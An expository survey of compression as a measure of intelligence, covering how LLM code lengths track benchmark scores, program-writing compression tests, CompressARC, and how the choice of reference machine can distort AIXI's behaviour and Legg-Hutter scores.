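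The correlation between average score and bits per character was −0.93, where −1 would put every point on a downward-sloping straight line. A model's average score differed from the fitted line by about three percentage points. Within each of the three areas the correlation was around −0.95, and it held for most individual benchmarks. Two models with unusual architectures, Mixtral and Jamba, fitted the line for programming as well as the others.

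How well compression tracks benchmark scores depends heavily on how closely the compressed text matches the task. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of program code. Even a modest mismatch had a noticeable effect. For MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from exams and textbooks, the correlation was −0.93 with compression of textbooks and −0.89 with compression of web pages. No single code length therefore tracks performance on every task.

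Huang and colleagues also left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. These models scored higher than their compression predicted, and they gave suspiciously high probabilities to even the least predictable words in the benchmark questions. The researchers concluded that Qwen's developers may have trained on some of the test material. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the strong correlation in mathematics holds for models whose scores the researchers trusted.

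Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear linear relationship between compression and scores on the older Python benchmarks among recent code models. They then widened the tests to several programming languages and to explaining, repairing and reasoning about code, and measured compression on repositories created between May and November 2024. The logarithm of the score correlated with bits per character at −0.956. Each equal reduction in bits per character therefore multiplies the score by a roughly constant factor, whereas on Huang and colleagues' line it would add a constant number of points. The logarithmic fit had half the typical error of a straight line. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier line was a short stretch of this curve. The curve can't continue indefinitely either, since no score can exceed 100%.

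The researchers' fit between code length and ability depends on averaging across types of task. It was clearly worse for each type alone, poor for the database language SQL, and absent on one multilingual benchmark, where some models produced long runs of repetition and noise. The researchers don't consider the fit accurate enough to calculate a model's ability from its code length.

### After fine-tuning

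Both studies concern *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, although Xuyang and colleagues briefly trained theirs on answer formats, using 4,995 examples and stopping as soon as nearly all answers were readable. The models people use have had further training, first on examples of good answers and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Huang and colleagues excluded these models because they no longer predict arbitrary text, only answers to queries.

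This training can make a model more useful while making it worse at compressing web pages. Suppose it raises the probability of the right answer to a question from 10% to 90%. The model becomes much more useful, but the code for the answer shortens by only 3.2 bits. If the same training lengthens the code for ordinary text by just 0.01 bits per character, a web page of 2,000 characters takes 20 more bits to encode.

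Huang and colleagues think a base model's compression may still predict how well its fine-tuned version performs, and they cite early evidence from mathematics for one family of models. If this holds up, code length would measure the quality of the base model but not what reinforcement learning adds to it, and that addition matters more now than it did in 2024.

### Asking for a short program

Fine-tuned models can still take a compression test if it asks them to write the compressed description themselves. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a sequence of bytes and asks for the shortest program that prints it. One example is a 74-byte sequence, which takes 592 bits uncompressed. It contains several runs of evenly spaced numbers, such as 110, 113, 116. A program that generates these runs and joins them takes 320 bits, including 181 for a list of numbers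 with no pattern. The program runs without the language model, so there is no reason to count the model's parameters as part of the compressed size. This avoids the problem of how to count parameters, which makes Chinchilla's figures so hard to interpret.

Yoran and colleagues tested language models on audio, Wikipedia text, human DNA and sequences generated by short programs. For 128-byte sequences of text, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a correct program 54% of the time and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model 6.5%. GPT-4o's correct programs for text, when compressed with gzip, were on average nearly twice the size of the text compressed the same way. The researchers checked a sample of correct programs by hand and found that more than 95% of those for real data simply repeated the input in some form.

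A program that writes out the data in full is always correct but saves no space, so the test has to measure length as well as correctness. Special training helped only with artificial sequences. Yoran and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a million artificial sequences and their programs. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, and its correct programs took up little more than half the space that gzip needed. On real data it solved at most 0.1%. The general-purpose models in the study date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

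SuperARC, a related test, requires finding the pattern behind mostly binary sequences of increasing complexity. José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the original C-test, reports that language models taking SuperARC mostly answered with the equivalent of "print the sequence", and finds this unsurprising. SuperARC's sequences can have more than one reasonable continuation, and its use of binary strings prevents language models from drawing on cultural knowledge.

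Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, takes the opposite approach and makes a language model the reference machine, so a "program" is a phrase in plain English. For example, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" produces the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". Each phrase that produces a sequence is scored by its code length, given the visible part of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model needs to carry it out. The item's difficulty is the lowest such score. As in the original C-test, the continuation must be beyond dispute. The letters a, b, b, c, c would fail, because "the nth letter n times" continues with c and "one a, then every letter twice" continues with d.

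The examiner starts from the rule and generates the sequence, which is much easier than finding the rule, so a model with 14 billion parameters could certify items that far stronger models could not solve. Across twelve models, difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with success, and the models' estimated ability correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The strongest model tested, GPT5Sol, still could not solve certified items spanning a range of about 190 bits. The test needs only a model's answers, so it works however the model was trained. But twelve models is a small sample, and the bits measure the difficulty of the items rather than how well the models compress anything.

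### A puzzle as the only data

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, test what compression can achieve with almost no data. Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the task is to apply the rule to one more grid. For each puzzle, their system, CompressARC, trains a 76,000-parameter network from scratch on that puzzle alone.

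CompressARC's network turns a set of random numbers, called z, into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid, including the missing one. The description of the puzzle has two parts. The first specifies z, and its length is the KL divergence between the learned distribution of z and a standard bell curve. The second corrects the network's output wherever it differs from the known grids, and its length is the cross-entropy. Over 2,000 steps, CompressARC adjusts the distribution of z and the network's weights to reduce the total length. The missing grid adds nothing to this total because there is no known answer to correct it towards, and whatever the network produces there becomes the solution. Ideally, a network that has found a compact way to produce the known grids will apply the same rule to the missing one, since treating it differently would take extra bits.

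In one puzzle, light blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on where it lies. After 50 steps the network copied the lines into the missing grid. By step 350 it had the right colours in most boxes, and by step 1,500 it had settled. Liao and Gu then found that nearly everything in z had fallen to zero except the positions of the lines and a table that matched colours to directions, which is close to the rule a person would write down.

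CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses each, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network, also trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, trained on internet-scale data, had already reached 87.5% on a comparable set in 2024, so CompressARC's result is notable for how little data it took.

However, much of what CompressARC needs is built into its design. Liao and Gu built the network so that swapping colours, rotating a grid or reordering the examples makes no difference by default, and gave it operations such as shifting by one cell. They used the training puzzles to improve this design. The system's abilities closely match its design. It can fill in regions, crop and connect dots, but it can't count, rotate a shape or simulate an agent that moves around.

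CompressARC also counts only the bits in z and the corrections, not those in the network's weights, which it learns afresh for each puzzle. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 1.2 million bits, whereas eight uncompressed grids of 20 by 20 cells in ten colours need only about 11,000. Liao and Gu call the omission "somewhat reckless". In one puzzle they saw the information in part of z collapse while the answer stayed the same, and they believe the uncounted weights had memorised that information. So the experiment supports the idea that a pressure towards short descriptions helps a well-designed network to generalise, but CompressARC does not find the shortest description of a puzzle, even approximately.

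### Counting bits for a whole system

A language model with a search engine or a chess program can do things that the model alone can't. Qin and Zhang measure such combinations by the length of the message that a receiver with the same model, tools and problem statement needs to reconstruct an object. The value of a component is the average number of bits by which it shortens the message.

| Task | Added component | Bits without it | Bits with it |
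|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed text | Tool that reverses it back | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| Chess games | List of legal moves | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Hidden parts of proteins | Related protein as a template | 201 per protein | 117 per protein |
| Protein of a given family | Feedback from a checking program | 403 per protein | 28 per protein |
| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

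The protein family doesn't require an exact copy, since any sequence that passes the same checks is acceptable. The sender can therefore try up to 32 random seeds and transmit the number of one that makes the system generate an acceptable protein. If none works, the sender encodes the original exactly. In another experiment, the reconstruction of a short story only had to preserve its meaning. Letting the sender try 64 summaries instead of one cut the message from 292 bits to 128. A system's code length therefore depends on how much computing it may use and on how strict the judge is.

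Qin and Zhang argue that measuring in bits can show progress that success rates miss. A component that raises the chance of success from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10) saves 90 bits, but the improvement would be invisible on a plot of success rates. The system still fails more than 99.9% of the time, though, so a user might reasonably not care about the 90 bits. In other cases, the bit count adds little information beyond the success rate. For example, feedback raised the share of acceptable proteins from 68% to 98% and saved 375 bits. Nearly all of that saving came from needing an exact encoding less often, since an exact encoding takes more than a thousand bits, judging by the averages, and a seed number takes five.

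In the chess experiment, the list of legal moves saves 3.3 bits per move because the model no longer assigns probability to impossible moves or stray text. The model predicts what human players did, and the experiment does not show that it would play better with the list.

As with Chinchilla, the message length doesn't include the shared parts. Qin and Zhang acknowledge that adding a tool changes the description language and moves information out of the message into the system. The measurement is useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same task, but as a measure of intelligence it would give the best score to a system whose "tool" is a table of the answers.

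### What a correlation can support

Language models with more parameters, more training data and more computing time predict text better and also answer more questions correctly, so the two measures would rise together even if neither caused the other. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Huang and colleagues compared models from many organisations, which rules out some peculiarities of a single model family as an explanation. But nearly all of the models were large networks trained to predict the next token on similar collections of text, and the researchers deliberately left out poorly trained ones.

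A definition has to hold for models outside such a group. Any weak language model can be combined with a stored copy of the test text. The new model gives half of its probability to the stored text and divides the other half in the same proportions as the weak model. It encodes the entire test text in one bit, and any other text in at most one bit more than the weak model uses. Its bits per character on the test are practically zero, but it gives the same answers to benchmark questions as the weak model.

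Huang and colleagues and Xuyang and colleagues both tested models on new text, which prevents a model from scoring well by having stored the test text. A specialized model can still score well, though. Delétang and colleagues trained a model with 38 million parameters on the first tenth of their gigabyte of Wikipedia. It compressed the full gigabyte to 6.4% of its original size, while Chinchilla, with nearly two thousand times as many parameters, compressed it to 8.3%. Nobody would take this as evidence that the smaller model is more intelligent.

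Counting the model's size in the compressed total also removes the benefit of a stored copy. But on that gigabyte, it puts gzip, at 32% of the original size, far ahead of Chinchilla, at 14,008%, and the order reverses only with much more data. A definition of intelligence based on total code length must therefore also specify how much data, and what kind, the system has to compress.

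## How the coding language and the weighting decide who scores highly

The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, so no one has to choose a test text. But the weights in that average, 2^(−K(μ)), depend on the reference machine, or programming language. For prediction, the invariance theorem limits the loss from a bad choice of language to a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter show that agents have no comparable guarantee. Making every program in a language about seven bits longer frees short codewords, and reassigning those codewords can put AIXI close to the lowest possible score, or an agent that does nothing close to the highest.

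### Why the invariance theorem does not cover agents

Suppose a predictor initially gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that the data will be all zeros and the remaining 1% to Solomonoff's usual prior. The first 1 in the data refutes the all-zeros hypothesis. Since the predictor gives any sequence at least a hundredth of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it, its code is never more than log2 100, or about 6.6 bits, longer than the code based on that prior. The predictor doesn't have to act to get this correction, because the next symbol arrives whatever it predicted.

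An agent gets evidence only about the actions it takes. Hutter proved that AIXI's forecasts of its own future rewards converge to the true values while it follows its policy, but the proof doesn't extend to actions it never tries. If a false belief about a button keeps AIXI from pressing it, the belief can last forever.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

Leike and Hutter's first construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to an AIXI agent that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. In the case of two possible actions, the altered machine reads the first m bits of every program as a key and the rest as an ordinary description of an environment. At each step, if the next bit of the key is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the environment unchanged. If the bit is 1, it passes the opposite action.

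All 2^m keys have the same length, so they have the same weight. Whichever button the agent presses, the environment is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1, and learning one bit of the key doesn't help with the next. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

This example is the less worrying of the two. The altered machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, so for a lifetime of a million steps, even the simplest environment takes more than a million bits to describe. The effect also disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

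### A prior that punishes disobedience

A small change to the language is enough to produce the *dogmatic prior*. The change takes any policy that a program can carry out, such as "always press left", and adds a modified copy of every environment. The copy behaves identically to the original as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the copy a share 1 − ε of the original's weight and leaves the original with the share ε. With ε = 0.01, AIXI starts out assigning a 99% probability to environments where deviating from the policy ends all future reward.

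As long as AIXI obeys, an environment and its twin give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between them at 99 to 1, after one step or after a billion. Suppose AIXI now considers pressing right. In the twins, that earns nothing from then on. In the originals it earns at most 1, since the theory scales values so that 1 is the most an agent can still collect. Pressing right is therefore worth at most

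0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01.

Pressing left is worth the same as it would be on the ordinary machine, because originals and twins treat it alike. If AIXI expects more than 0.01 from continuing to press left, then left is the only optimal action. (Leike and Hutter's earlier version uses one feared environment that imitates the whole universal mixture. It keeps 1/1.01, or 99.01%, of the belief, and deviating is worth at most 0.0099.)

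If the left button really gives a reward of 0.2 at every step and the right one gives 1, this AIXI collects a fifth of the reward it could, even though it predicts its own rewards very accurately. Pressing the right button once would refute every twin, but it will consider doing so only if the reward it expects from the left button falls to almost nothing, because it then has little to lose.

The same construction can make AIXI worse than chance at predicting a sequence. Suppose each correct guess of the next bit gives a reward of 1, and the prescribed policy gets only every third bit right. The policy gets a third of the maximum reward, which is enough to keep AIXI following it, although random guessing would get half.

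Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, ran a small computable variant of AIXI with a dogmatic prior. The agent starts in the corner of a grid and assigns high probability, but not certainty, to the neighbouring squares being traps. It would lose 5 points per step for ever in a trap, but only 1 point per step by waiting. The grid contains no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of how AIXI can fail to approach optimal behaviour.

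Leike's thesis adds a prior aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate of its own future reward, among those for which it can find a proof that the estimate is not too high. The prior is based on an altered reference machine that spends part of each step searching for a contradiction in arithmetic and outputs an impossible value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, that never happens, and the machine gives the same outputs as before. But by Gödel's theorem arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't find the proof it needs for any program and has none to follow.

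### From a biased prior to a biased score

An agent's Legg-Hutter score is its expected reward under the prior over environments. Any strange prior is therefore also a strange scoring rule.

Suppose that doing nothing scores 0.3 on an ordinary machine, and that an examiner adopts the dogmatic weights with "do nothing" as the prescribed policy. Doing nothing still scores 0.3, because the twins reward it exactly as the originals do. No policy earns more than 0.3 in the twins or more than 1 in the originals, so the highest possible score is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.307, which is only 0.007 above the idle agent's score. An agent that does anything on the first step scores at most 0.01.

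An examiner can guarantee that AIXI scores near the bottom by weighting the environments to penalize its first action. Leike and Hutter give 99% of the weight to an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action and full reward after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Changing AIXI can also lower its score under the ordinary scoring rule. An AIXI whose dogma prescribes a terrible policy will score about as badly as that policy.

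*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) had already shown how to do this with a longer record of AIXI's behaviour. AIXI is uncomputable, but a table of its actions in the first n steps, for every possible history, is finite, so some program contains it. That program can define an environment that gives AIXI no reward during those steps and gives a rival the full reward.

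Hibbard then builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces this environment. Every program of the old machine still works with n + 1 zeros in front of it. Other programs that start with fewer zeros never halt. The chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and with n = 10, all other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. If nearly all the reward falls within the first ten steps, the rival scores about 0.5 and AIXI about 0.

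Dropping the weights doesn't help. A policy can be called *Pareto optimal*, without using weights, if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is. If another policy ever chooses differently from a given policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's choice and 0 forever after the other's. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

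### The search for a natural machine

The obvious objection, that nobody would choose such a machine, has some merit. In an ordinary language, a twin needs extra code for the prescribed policy and for the rule that stops the rewards. If that code takes 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight, so the threat of lost rewards hardly matters. The dogmatic machine instead makes the twin's description shorter than the original's. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines should count as unnatural, but it is hard to say in general what "natural" means.

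Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols the reference machine may have. They also found that, for the simple agents they considered, the choice among natural machines made little difference to the ranking. A size limit would exclude Hibbard's machine once the table of AIXI's actions is long, but it may not exclude a dogma such as "do nothing", which is very short to write down.

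Another test would accept a machine only if short interpreters can translate programs between it and an ordinary machine in both directions. The indifference prior fails this test for long lifetimes, because the translation takes m bits. The dogmatic machine does much better. With ε = 0.01, it needs about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it is short when the policy is simple. The test also requires someone to choose which machine counts as ordinary, as Leike and Hutter point out.

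Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by weighting machines according to how easily others can simulate them. Each machine simulates the others with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the interpreters, so machines that are easy to simulate should end up with more weight. The method requires the weights to settle into a stable distribution, but Müller proved that no such distribution exists.

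*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. This removes the choice of language in principle, but an examiner would have no practical way to find the smallest device. According to the same paper, Solomonoff had found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. A predictor's language may reasonably reflect what its user already knows, but this is harder to accept in a scoring rule, because two examiners who know different things would rank the same agents differently.

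Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on the choice of machine might be useful. Choosing a machine on which chess environments have short programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. On this view, though, there is a family of Legg-Hutter scores rather than a single one, and each examiner has to defend the choice of score.

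Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments first. Practice would help an ordinary AIXI whose first action leads to disaster under a rigged score, since it could start differently in the next sample. It would not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, which would obey that prior during practice too, as long as obeying brought a little reward.

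Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts later rewards has to start collecting them early, while its beliefs still come mostly from its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration, and on any machine its average shortfall from the optimal value shrinks to zero. But it must take actions that it expects to lose a great deal of reward or to be extremely dangerous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap where even the best available policy earns very little, so there is no shortfall. The score still depends on the machine as much as before, because BayesExp changes only the agent.

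### How much do simple environments count?

Simple environments have the largest weights even on an unobjectionable machine. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, make the stronger claim that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have about 95% of the weight.

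The stronger claim could hold only on an unusual machine. An environment with a complexity of at most 4 has a weight of at least 1/16, so sixteen of them would use up all the codewords and leave none for any others. With fifteen, every other program would have to start with the same four bits. In most languages, four bits aren't enough to describe any environment.

Alexander's claim is harder to judge, because each complex environment has very little weight, but the number of possible environments grows exponentially with complexity. For example, a music box might repeat a tune of n notes, each high or low, and reward the agent for guessing the next note. Its program uses c bits for the mechanism, a few bits to state n, and n bits for the tune. Each additional note halves the weight of a single tune but doubles the number of tunes. These effects cancel, so the total weight of all tunes of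 length n depends only on c and the number of bits needed to state n.

A simple code for n takes about 2 log2 n bits, which gives all tunes of that length a combined weight of about 2^(−c)/n². A shorter code takes about log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n bits, which gives them about 2^(−c)/(n (log2 n)²). The table shows how much of the music boxes' total weight belongs to tunes longer than n.

| n | Weight of one tune, as a multiple of 2^(−c) (simple code) | Share of longer tunes, simple code | Share of longer tunes, economical code |
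|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^(−5) | 5.8% | 20% |
| 100 | 8 × 10^(−35) | 0.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^(−308) | 0.06% | 7% |

The last column is the relevant one because K is the length of the shortest program. Tunes of at most 100 notes get most of the weight, as we would expect from Alexander's objection. But the weight on longer tunes falls off very slowly, and a tenth of the weight is enough to separate agents that do equally well on short tunes. The weight of the music boxes relative to the simplest environments depends on c, which again depends on the machine.

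Hibbard observes that on any machine, a finite set of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. This is true of any convergent sum, but the set can be enormous. Covering 93% of the music boxes' weight requires every tune of up to 1,000 notes, and there are more than 2^1,000 of them.

A long description does not make an environment difficult, however. A music box that plays a thousand random notes has high complexity, but an agent with a good memory can predict the tune after hearing it once. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with a complicated part that an agent can reach only by taking one particular sequence of n actions. If there are two actions to choose from at each step, an agent that acts at random has a 1 in 2^n chance of ever reaching it. Complex environments therefore have more weight than the objection allows, but much of that weight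 may go to environments that test only simple skills.

The timing of rewards further reduces the influence of complex environments. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to 1. If a music box gives most of its reward while the tune plays for the first time, an agent with a perfect memory gets hardly more than one that guesses. Hibbard suggests giving agents more time in more complex environments before the rewards count.

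Equal weights would be worse. Hibbard considers all environments with a given number of internal states that never return to an earlier state. For any state and action, each possible reward occurs in equally many of these environments. Averaged across them, the agent's next reward is therefore the mean of the possible rewards, whatever it has observed or does. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5. A useful score therefore has to favour environments with regularities, so that past observations carry information about the future. Hibbard proposes writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and a maximum program length so that no single environment dominates.

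### Environments in which actions hardly matter

Some of the shortest programs produce the same observation and the same reward forever. Every agent gets the same reward in these environments, so they don't affect the ranking, but they make the scores hard to interpret. Suppose they have 80% of the weight and give an average reward of 0.5, which adds 0.40 to every agent's score. If an idle agent averages 0.3 in the remaining environments and a skilled one averages 0.9, their total scores are 0.46 and 0.58. The skilled agent gets three times as much reward in the environments where skill matters, but its score is only 26% higher.

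Trivial agents also benefit from environments that happen to reward their habit. In the earlier example with two buttons, the agent that always pressed left scored 0.125, nearly two-thirds of the switcher's score.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose two restrictions. One is to use only *reward-sensitive* environments, in which the agent always has at least two sequences of up to n actions that lead to different total rewards. This excludes environments with constant rewards or dead ends, including the twins of the dogmatic prior, in which the agent can get no reward after it deviates. A twin that gave tiny, varying rewards would still qualify unless the test also required a minimum difference between the totals, which they mention as an option.

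This rule allows permanent mistakes, as long as later actions still affect the reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want to keep such mistakes because mistakes in real environments often can't be undone. The rule excludes many ordinary games, such as draughts, where a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring of such games, for instance so that losing after 45 moves counts as better than losing after 25.

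An environment is *balanced* if its rewards range from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected total reward is zero. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and each cell has a button. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell gives a reward of 1, the black ball's cell gives −1, and the empty cell gives 0. Four arrangements occur with equal probability. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, and the black ball is never in the first cell.

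| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always press the first button | 0.5 |
| Always press the second | −0.25 |
| Always press the third | −0.25 |
| Press at random | 0 |
| Press the white ball's button | 1 |

Random behaviour now scores zero, but an agent can still earn half the maximum by always pressing the first button and ignoring the balls. Balance within each environment is therefore not enough.

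Alexander and Hutter add a mirror image of each environment, in which every reward becomes an equal punishment and vice versa. They prove that a machine can give each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, by starting every program with a keyword that sets whether the signs are reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves the same way in both environments, so its rewards cancel and its score is exactly zero. In the two-button example, including mirror images of equal weight lowers the score for always pressing left from 0.125 to 0, and the switcher's score from 0.198 to about 0.057.

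This prevents an examiner from giving the highest score to "do nothing", but the choice of machine still matters. Suppose a heavily weighted environment opens with a small reward, then rewards pressing left and punishes pressing right. Its mirror image opens with a small punishment, then rewards pressing right and punishes pressing left. An agent that presses left after a reward and right after a punishment scores well in both, while an agent with the opposite habit scores badly in both. The sign keyword can be added to any machine, including one rigged to give these environments heavy weight.

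### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to turn the definition into a test that works for people, animals and machines of any speed. They call it an *anytime intelligence test* because an examiner could stop it at any moment and still have an approximate score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test uses a finite sample of environments and a limited number of steps in each. As in the C-test, complexity is the program's length plus the logarithm of a running time, which here is the longest time the environment takes to respond. The score is the average reward per step. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward, which would make that average shrink towards zero as the test went on, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe drop the limit. In practice, low rewards can be given without punishment. An ape, for example, could get no fruit for a reward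 below −1/3, one piece for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for a reward above 1/3.

The anytime test also adapts the complexity of the environments to the examinee. Simple environments can't distinguish capable agents, while complex ones take so long to learn that a capable agent may do no better than chance in a short trial. An adaptive test doesn't need to set in advance how much each level of complexity counts, and it gives complex environments more influence than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

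### Scores from random programs

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula and estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight one-character instructions, and ran each program as an environment. The probability of generating a program falls exponentially with its length, so sampling supplies the weights and they didn't need to calculate K. They added an instruction to BF that writes a random symbol, and they let the environment read the agent's previous actions. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, which gives an agent that acts at random an expected score of zero.

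In each step, the program's first output became the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next output became the observation. Legg and Veness threw out programs that never read input, never wrote output, or needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. All rewards in a trial counted equally.

They tested six agents. Random chooses actions by chance. Freq ignores its observations and usually picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard learning algorithms that estimate the long-term value of each action in each situation, and HLQ(λ) is a version that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a predictive model and planning with simulated futures. Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs, except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time.

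After trials of 100,000 steps, the ranking from lowest to highest was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. Random scored zero, as intended. In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower and kept their order, except that MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Letting MC-AIXI simulate more futures when planning consistently raised its score. Raising its context depth, which limits how large a world model it can learn, seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure.

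The experiment also gives some evidence about the weight of simple environments. Of 200,000 usable programs, nearly 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a considerable share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting and many with about 30 symbols incomprehensible. If all symbols are equally likely, each takes a little over three bits, so 30 symbols take about 100 bits. On this machine, Alexander's limit of 100 bits would therefore include environments that Legg and Veness could not understand. Program length overstates complexity, though, since a long program can have a much shorter equivalent.

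Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran a related test in small environments with three, six or nine randomly connected states. People did no better than a simple version of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit people. The choice of environments can thus hide differences that would be obvious in another setting.

Legg and Veness chose BF because it is simple and easy to sample from. They expect a machine resembling the list-based language Lisp to favour agents good with lists, and one resembling the logic language Prolog to favour agents good with logical rules. They tested only much smaller changes. They changed the number of symbols on the tape, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the computing limit, and the results stayed qualitatively the same. They describe the experiment as a single data point, but are somewhat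 encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

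## Measuring the code length of futures that have not happened

Every measurement so far had something to encode, such as a gigabyte of Wikipedia or a thousand coin flips. An agent that is deciding what to do has to compare futures instead. At most one of them will happen, and none has happened yet, so the agent can only calculate an *expected* code length:

−Σ Q(x) log2 P(x), summed over all outcomes x.

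Q is the agent's forecast, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a certain action, and P is the model that sets the code. The formula is cross-entropy. When it is applied to past data, the outcomes are observed, and mistakes in the model lengthen the code. Future outcomes have to come from the agent's own forecast, so the result depends heavily on the choice of P.

### Coding the future with the agent's own forecast

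The simplest choice is to base the code on the forecast itself, so that P = Q. The expected code length is then −Σ Q(x) log2 Q(x), the entropy of the forecast, and an agent that minimises it picks the action whose result it finds most predictable. Suppose a left button never does anything and a right button delivers a meal nine times out of ten. The entropy is 0 bits for left and 0.47 for right, so the agent presses left. The figures would be the same if the right button delivered an electric shock instead of a meal, because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Taken to its limit, this rule sends an agent to a dark, silent room, where its observations are easy to predict.

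Scoring a forecast by the code length expected under its own probabilities also hides errors. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a forecaster who believes the figure is 99% expects to use 0.08 bits per flip but will need 0.68 on average. A forecaster who has the bias right expects to use 0.47 bits, which is also the average they will need. A few hundred flips would expose the first forecaster's error, but until then the overconfident forecast has the shorter expected code.

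### Two ways to extend free energy

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, has to deal with the same problem. For observations that have already arrived, it uses a quantity called *variational free energy*. The agent has a model p(o, x) of how observations o arise from hidden states x. After an observation, it forms a belief Q(x|o) about the hidden state, usually an approximate one. The free energy is

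F = E[log2 Q(x|o) − log2 p(o, x)],

where E is the average over that belief. (The literature uses natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the answer in bits.) F is never less than −log2 p(o), the code length of the observation, and it equals that length when the belief follows Bayes' rule exactly.

Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that the pavement is wet 90% of the time after rain and 10% of the time otherwise. A wet pavement has a probability of 1/2, so its code length is one bit. An agent that sees it and correctly raises its belief in rain to 90% has a free energy of one bit. Encoding the wet pavement given the agent's belief about the weather takes 0.47 bits, and the KL divergence between its new belief and its old one adds 0.53. If the agent leaves its belief at 50%, the KL divergence is zero, but encoding the pavement takes 1.74 bits. The two parts of free energy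 resemble the two parts of an MDL description, and CompressARC minimised a sum of the same form when it fitted a puzzle.

Friston's theory holds that living things act so as to keep their free energy low, and planning therefore requires a free energy for observations that haven't arrived. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, compare two candidates. Both replace p with a biased model p̃, which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. Both also average over the observations that the agent expects if it follows a policy π:

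Free energy of the future = E[log2 Q(x|o) − log2 p̃(o, x)]

Expected free energy = E[log2 Q(x|π) − log2 p̃(o, x)]

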